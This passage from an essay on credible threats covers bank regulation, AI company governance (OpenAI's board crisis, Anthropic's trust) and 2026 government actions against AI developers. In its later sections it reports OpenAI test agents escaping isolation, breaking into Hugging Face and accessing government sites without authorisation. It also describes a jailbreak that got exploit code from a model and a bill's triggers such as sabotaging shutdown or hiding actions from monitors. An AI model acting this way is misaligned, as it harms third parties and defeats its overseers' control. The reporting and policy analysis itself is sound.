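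Prompt corrective action has a weaker record in severe crises. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. Reported capital often falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad, so supervisors acted only when the damage was already large. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its bonds had lost much of their market value, but the capital measure left out most of that loss. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next.

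Two days later the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including large uninsured ones, because it feared runs on other banks. It did not protect shareholders. The episode may therefore have kept shareholders afraid of closure while giving large depositors less reason to choose their banks carefully.

### Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required the largest banks to prepare for an orderly failure. In a resolution, authorities take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services running. They can also use a bail-in, which turns some of the bank's bonds into shares so that creditors rather than taxpayers rebuild its capital.

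Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022 and again in March 2023, and a loan of up to 50 billion Swiss francs from the central bank did not stop them. On 19 March the authorities announced that the country's largest bank, UBS, would buy Credit Suisse. The government used emergency powers to bypass a shareholder vote and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses beyond the first 5 billion.

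The Swiss regulator, FINMA, said it had prepared a resolution and could have carried it out. It preferred the merger because it thought a merger was less likely to spread the crisis to other banks. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. No country had resolved a bank of this global importance before, and she thought it was the wrong time to experiment.

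Later that year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, judged that resolution had been a workable alternative. But it also identified obstacles, including the legal difficulty of giving shares to bondholders in the United States at short notice. The authorities had only a weekend, and they would have been blamed if a court or a market had reacted badly.

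The authorities' choice of a merger over resolution for Credit Suisse shows that a threat may need to pass a harder test than *C* < *H*. Resolution may well have been better than letting the bank collapse, but the authorities also compared it with the merger. A powerholder will use its power only if that is better for it than every other option it has at the time, including options that a target cannot rule out in advance.

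Credit Suisse's investors lost money in the merger. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, less than half of the bank's market value two days earlier. FINMA also cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked the legal authority to cancel them, and FINMA appealed. Investors in other banks could still conclude that a failure would be expensive for them, even if the authorities avoided a formal resolution.

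That prospect had not made Credit Suisse's managers run the bank safely. Neither had lesser measures, including more than ten enforcement proceedings that FINMA completed against the bank in about a decade. FINMA cannot fine banks. After the collapse, it asked for that power and for rules to hold senior managers personally responsible.

The merger also made any future threat harder to carry out. UBS's balance sheet is now roughly twice Switzerland's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. If UBS failed, the authorities would have to find a foreign buyer, nationalize it or attempt the kind of resolution they avoided in 2023.

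## Case reports: boards, investors and staff at AI companies

A company's board can hold a power that endangers the company, even if that power is not legally called dissolution. The best-known example is the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations could no longer cover the cost of building advanced AI. The nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit arm so that it could put safety ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal.

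### The board's authority and how it used it

The directors were legally very hard to remove. Under OpenAI's bylaws, only directors could elect or remove directors. Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* quotes Alexander Reid, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, as saying that only judges or state attorneys general could force them out. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019 but had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company.

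On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. They gave the public little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

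More about their reasons emerged in 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, another of the four, described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She also said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

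If these accounts are accurate, the directors' power to dismiss Altman did not make him keep them well informed. He had some reason not to fear dismissal, since they had long tolerated his failure to do so.

Hood, Hudson and Atkinson (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* that by Monday afternoon almost 95 per cent of the staff had threatened to resign. They demanded that the directors step down and reinstate Altman. Microsoft had meanwhile hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's employees. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

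### How the staff changed the cost of use

Some invented numbers show why the board might have dismissed Altman on Friday and taken him back the next week without changing its opinion of him. Suppose the directors thought that keeping him would harm the nonprofit's mission by 10. Dismissing him would cost 4 if the staff stayed and 50 if most of them left. If *r* is the chance that they leave, dismissal is the better choice when

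4(1 − *r*) + 50*r* < 10,

or when *r* is below about 13 per cent. The directors may have thought on Friday that a mass departure was very unlikely. By Monday they could hardly think so. Even a one-in-five chance would have raised the expected cost to 13.2, so they did not need to believe everyone who had signed.

The staff's threat to leave had its own credibility problem, because leaving could cost them a lot of money. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that investors were threatening to withdraw from the purchase, so staying without Altman might have cost employees that money too. Microsoft's job offer then gave them somewhere else to work. Leaving also looked safer to each employee as more colleagues planned to do it, because shares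 in a company without engineers would be worth little. The board gave way before anyone found out how many employees would have left.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could have made a harsher threat, to withhold computing power and money from OpenAI. OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and according to Kahn it had received only a fraction of the money Microsoft had promised. OpenAI might have sued, but the damage would have come long before a judgment. Microsoft would also have suffered, because its own products used OpenAI's models. Hiring OpenAI's staff was much easier to threaten, because Microsoft would have gained some of the world's most sought-after researchers.

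Altman's supporters had good reason to keep pressing for a renegotiation after the board removed him, because the board could easily reinstate him, whereas dissolving a company is permanent.

### An empty power or a badly used one

Many observers concluded that the board had never really held the power. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who pointed out that the directors could legally go on running OpenAI forever, but asked what the point would be if everyone had left to join Altman at Microsoft. Kahn thought OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by coming to rely on it for most of its money and computing.

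On this view, the board had the legal authority to act and, for a weekend, the willingness, but it lacked the practical ability. In Zagare's terms, its threat was not capable, because Altman would not have been much worse off running the same team at Microsoft.

Others thought the directors had used a real power badly. Paul Washington, who studies corporate governance at The Conference Board, told Hood and colleagues that the staff letter might have been avoidable if employees had known more about who held power at OpenAI and how they used it. He also said every company needs a plan for replacing its leaders. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

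OpenAI's board could have prepared better by publishing its reasons for firing Altman, lining up a successor whom the staff trusted and speaking to Microsoft beforehand. These steps would have made a walkout less likely or less damaging. But preparations take time and can leak. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

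A case from 2014 suggests that OpenAI's unusual structure was not the main difficulty. Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, removed its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees and customers protested for several weeks, and he got his job back. Market Basket had neither a nonprofit board nor a counterpart to Microsoft. A popular leader whose staff will leave with him seems to be hard to dismiss in quite different kinds of company.

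Better preparation would probably have won over some of OpenAI's staff, who were angry partly because they had not been given an explanation. The board would still have depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and employees would still have had an interest in selling their shares. One badly prepared attempt is not enough evidence to judge whether a careful one would have succeeded.

The directors' values also mattered. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A board that fully agreed with her might have rated the loss from a walkout at 9 instead of 50, and would then have kept to its decision even if every employee had left. Sutskever evidently disagreed with her, so the staff's threat worked partly by dividing the board.

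### What replaced the old board's power

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to Altman's removal and return. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It changed the plan after objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares.

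In those talks, the attorneys general could threaten to withhold their agreement to the restructuring, which was a much more credible threat than a dissolution suit would have been. OpenAI wanted their agreement, and half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. A refusal would have left OpenAI as it was, which would have harmed the company far more than the two states. The attorneys general could therefore get terms from a company that neither of them would have wanted to close.

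California's terms appear in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025). As long as the foundation holds its special shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or liquidate.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings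 and receives the same information as its directors.

Halting a release is a graduated measure. The company loses some revenue but keeps its chief executive, its staff and its other products. It can also comply and release the model later. Employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a month's delay than over the loss of a leader, so the committee has less to fear from using its power than the old board did.

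The delay could still be expensive for the foundation. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* puts the foundation's stake in the company at about 26 per cent. Fortune (2025) values Microsoft's 27 per cent at about $135 billion, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. A halt that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion.

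The memorandum is meant to keep this loss out of the decision. On safety and security, it requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, said the requirement to enshrine the mission was critical. But a director who worries about revenue can present that worry as concern for the mission, for instance by arguing that a less careful rival will take the lead if OpenAI waits. A court would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

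The agreements also let most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires only that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of them, including Kolter, not sit on it. Many of the foundation's directors may therefore be judging themselves when they consider removing the company's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit's board tried to do something like that in 2023, but the outcome does little to weaken his point.

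The attorneys general monitor the company from outside. California must get at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of the state. Senior managers must be available to meet the state's officials every quarter. A San Francisco court would settle disputes about the agreement. The memorandum sets no fixed penalties, but attorneys general have broad powers over nonprofits. According to Reuters, these range from changing the leadership to shutting an organisation down, usually after officials find fraud or illegal conflicts of interest. Reid thought the presence of attorneys general typically got results even if they never went to court.

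New York's failure to dissolve the NRA suggests that a judge would try other remedies before closing a large organisation. California also has economic reasons not to shut OpenAI down. Its memorandum with the company refers to thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. These benefits were part of the case for letting OpenAI restructure, and California would lose them if the company closed.

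### The powers during the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

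The safety committee can impose this kind of decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained it publicly. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports Jain as saying that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in reporting its actions to them.

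Managers who expect a veto have a reason to delay a model themselves, so the committee's power may explain their decision. The explanation may equally be their own alarm after the summer's incidents, or pressure from officials and the public. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, published in late 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one.

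This secrecy does not necessarily weaken the power inside OpenAI, since the managers the committee is supposed to restrain would know about any earlier veto. But it prevents managers at other companies from learning about vetoes, and it leaves the attorneys general dependent on what OpenAI tells them. The public cannot tell whether the committee has intervened often or never.

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) publicly announced that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had demanded more information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November he sued. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the foundation that is supposed to restrain it, and describes the attack on Hugging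 Face as foreseeable.

Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, could be brought against a company that had never signed an agreement with the state. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. All of these remedies are less severe than dissolution.

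The penalties might be very small. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, they would together owe $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits seem much more likely to matter. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had yet ruled on the claims.

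The 2025 conditions had been in force for almost nine months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so neither the conditions nor the state's wider powers prevented the attack. Deterrence may have had little chance to work, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. Managers cannot stop an attack they do not know about, though the threat of a penalty can make them pay for better monitoring.

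Private plaintiffs have had less success than the attorneys general. Musk also accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, but an advisory jury sided with the company and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI executives, gave an outside body power over its board before OpenAI's crisis. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the outside body is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose a growing number of directors. Kahn reported in 2023 that the trust would have the right to choose a majority within four years.

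The trust has an ordinary power to elect directors, which it can use without a crisis. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Replacing one director is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. By electing directors, the trustees can show that they are willing to act, and managers who want to keep the board's confidence have a reason to listen to the trustees.

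A board majority chosen by the trust could still face the difficulty that defeated OpenAI's directors. If it dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave, and a cloud provider or investor could offer them jobs. The trustees would lose no money, but if they think the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI companies, they would see its collapse as a heavy loss.

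Stockholders can also change the trust and its powers. Anthropic said in September 2023 that a large enough supermajority could do so without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The company presented this as a safeguard in case an experimental design went wrong. It wanted to see how the trust worked before recommending it to others.

The trust's security depends heavily on the size of the supermajority required to remove its powers. At a hypothetical threshold of 75 per cent, holders of just over a quarter of the votes could protect the trust. At 90 per cent, just over a tenth would be enough. If a few founders and employees who support the trust hold that many votes, other investors cannot remove its powers. Otherwise, the trustees may hesitate to choose a director whom investors strongly oppose.

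Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety policies of AI companies, argued in 2024 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the stockholder majority needed to overrule the trustees, so he could not rule out that stockholders could do this fairly easily. Publishing the threshold would help settle the question. If it turned out to be high, publishing it would also make the trust's power more credible, because managers and investors would all know that they could not easily remove that power.

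### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI held an unusual power over Microsoft, its largest investor. Their agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. A declaration would have removed much of the value of their relationship without closing either company.

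A vague definition would have given OpenAI considerable freedom to choose when to declare AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that, under a stricter test agreed in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, so Microsoft had little reason to fear a valid declaration soon. But the test depended on what systems *could* earn, so the two companies could still dispute whether OpenAI had met it.

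Fortune reports that people saw the clause as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature declaration. Such a worry can affect a negotiation even if the declaration is unlikely. Suppose the rights were worth 100 to Microsoft. If Microsoft saw a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI would make the declaration and an even chance that a court would uphold it, its expected loss would be 5, so it would give up anything worth less than 5 to remove the clause.

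In 2023 OpenAI could hardly have used the clause against the company that supplied all its computing. By 2025 it was also buying computing from other suppliers, so it would have lost less in a break with Microsoft. But it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, so each side had something the other wanted. Their October 2025 agreement changed so many terms at once that nobody can say how much the clause was worth to OpenAI.

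That agreement kept the clause but weakened it. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even after AGI. Because of the panel, OpenAI could no longer use a premature declaration as a bluff. Microsoft would have found a well-founded declaration harder to contest, but would have lost much less from it.

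| Terms in force | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Rights to the technology from that point on |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusive rights, access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms in April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, subject to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this wording to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it had.

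Before this agreement, Microsoft also had a threat that it did not use. OpenAI had planned to buy computing from Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) says that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. A lawsuit would have damaged OpenAI, of which Microsoft owned roughly a quarter. The April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider and ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, so both companies gave up rights that would have been expensive to enforce.

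## Case reports: governments and AI developers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

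Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

### The order and its legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

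Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department applied this regulation to foreign nationals of every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

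Using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau treated remote access to software as outside its control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it. Under the bureau's own rules, potential access to a technology also does not count as a release of it. This counters a possible reply, considered in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that a rival with enough access could train its own model on the answers.

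Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the order had a plausible legal basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn it, and the department lifted it a week later. Arthur Andersen's clients had left years before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. A developer could likewise lose most of a model's early sales before a court decided whether an order was lawful.

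### Two accounts of the reason

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak was grave and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead described a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor vulnerabilities, and said the government had given only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)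 reported that the company later tested older models on the same task and that all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Kessler told the committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a demand from the administration, so the power failed to compel the company before the department used it. But Anthropic had little reason to expect an export order, because ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Like GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated crises, the administration was more willing to act than its opponent had reason to think.

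### What the suspension cost

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best models just after their launch. Its customers had to move their work to other models, and their contracts often did not specify who should pay for the move. Spencer Fane notes that the suspension fell between the short outages for which customers usually get a credit and the long ones that let them cancel.

The government had less to lose. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most users had a substitute. The department was also using a regulatory power, not cancelling a purchase, so it could not owe damages for breach of contract as the café owner would.

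Many of the remaining losses fell on people who had no part in the decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security experts feared that American companies would remove abilities that defenders use to find and repair flaws, while Chinese developers kept them. A powerholder that does not bear these losses may act even when the country as a whole loses more than it gains. Whether *C* < *H* holds therefore depends on the losses and harms that matter to the people who decide.

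Some of the harm from the ban would have grown with time. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department made the rest of the order easier to maintain by restoring access where its absence did the most damage.

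### The terms of release

In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

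These terms are consistent with Wickelgren's argument that a reversible threat brings better terms than an irreversible one. Each day Fable 5 stayed offline cost Anthropic more, and the department could end the suspension whenever it got what it wanted.

But the department may not have gained much. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it said its commitments combined this earlier work with new proposals. It had also argued publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. The new filter is the clearest concession, but if Anthropic was right about the older models, the filter blocked something that anyone could get elsewhere.

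Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter does not define criteria for doing so or guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic now has good reason to believe the department would act again, but less idea of what it must do to prevent that.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the request of two White House offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released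 the models to the public on 9 July, after further government tests.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement in its announcement, saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). It accepted the restriction anyway, two weeks after the government had taken a rival's models off the market, and seems to have feared the same treatment. The Information described a "new normal" for AI companies after the dispute with Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models.

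There are other explanations. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days, so OpenAI might have agreed to a similar request without the suspension. Anthropic had itself limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, before anyone had used export controls on a model. Altman told staff that a limited launch was the quickest way to a wide one, and he said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", though he disliked the government "picking the customers" (CNA).

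Suppose OpenAI agreed to the limited launch only because it feared a forced withdrawal. Suppose also that it lost 1 unit for each day of the limited launch and would have lost 3 for each day of a withdrawal, because customers would already be relying on the model. Its loss was then 13 units over the 13-day limited launch, and would have been 54 over an 18-day withdrawal. On these rough figures, OpenAI should have agreed only if it put the chance of a withdrawal above 13/54, or about 24 per cent. That is much higher than the 4.8 per cent in the basic game, because the penalty here is only about four times the loss from complying.

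But on 26 June nobody knew when Anthropic would get Fable 5 back. If OpenAI feared a six-month withdrawal, at a cost of 540, a 2.4 per cent chance of one would have been enough. The open-ended order may therefore have frightened other developers more than an 18-day suspension announced in advance would have.

The White House denied that OpenAI had needed its approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. This was probably legally correct, but a company may agree to a request it is free to refuse because the government has just acted against another company. Evidence of what OpenAI's managers said to one another before they agreed would help show whether they had the export order in mind.

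### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The administration had already punished Anthropic once in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation followed in March. This label restricts the use of a company's products in defence work, including by other contractors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the government normally reserves it for foreign adversaries.

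The department depended on Claude to some extent. In July 2025 it had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic said Claude was the first leading AI model on the department's classified networks. During the dispute, officials also threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that this contradicted their other threat, since officials were treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

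Hegseth made his threat easier to carry out by giving the department up to six months to replace Claude. OpenAI agreed almost immediately to supply models for classified networks, which gave the department an alternative. Anthropic would have been unwise to assume that the department's reliance on Claude protected it.

The threat was thus credible, but Anthropic still kept its restrictions. The whole contract was worth about 0.3 per cent of the annual revenue Anthropic had reached by July. The designation could have cost it much more by driving away other defence contractors, but giving in would have meant dropping two of its best-known commitments.

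Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's directives, finding that they appeared designed to punish Anthropic rather than address a real security concern. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under a separate statute while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in June, when Hegseth cited the export order on Fable 5 as proof that he had been right to remove the company.

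The export order did more than the designation to change Anthropic's conduct within days. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose a customer, but it could not lawfully sell Fable 5 abroad without a licence. Individuals who deliberately break export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to take general-purpose AI models off the European market, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until 2 August 2026. By late November it had held this power for less than four months, so it is too early to judge from its record how willing it is to use it.

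Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model if the developer has not supplied enough information, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. Article 93 then lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that is well supported by evidence, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

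This resembles what happened between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, except that the bargaining can come before the withdrawal, so a developer has a chance to comply before it loses any sales. The slower process is also less frightening, because a developer that breaks the rules can expect some warning before the Commission acts.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for ignoring one. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher, so it can be small relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. If a developer's annual revenue rose from $20 billion to $60 billion, and a fifth of the new total came from Europe, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while withdrawing all its models from Europe would cost it $12 billion a year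 in revenue. If a single model earned more than a twentieth of that European revenue, withdrawing it would cost the developer more in a year than one fine. The Commission would then have to fine it repeatedly, or rely on the developer's wish to stay on good terms with regulators and customers.

The Commission has its own reasons to hesitate before ordering a recall. European companies depend heavily on American models, and Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Asking a developer to improve a model's safeguards would carry much less risk, so developers should expect the Commission to ask for that first.

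### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give the government an explicit shutdown power. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

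Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests an AI system must meet for the bill to cover it. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. The second test would exclude a young company's new model, however dangerous, until it had earned that much in a year.

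The department could act only after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists many triggers, including a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from its monitors or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Other triggers include unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and the pursuit of a goal the system's developer never intended. This last trigger could cover many ordinary malfunctions.

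An order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so the bill includes graduated measures as well as full shutdown. The department could first tell a company to limit access, cut the system's computing power or disable one ability. It could also have companies move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. A shutdown would then disrupt the public less, which would make the threat of one more credible.

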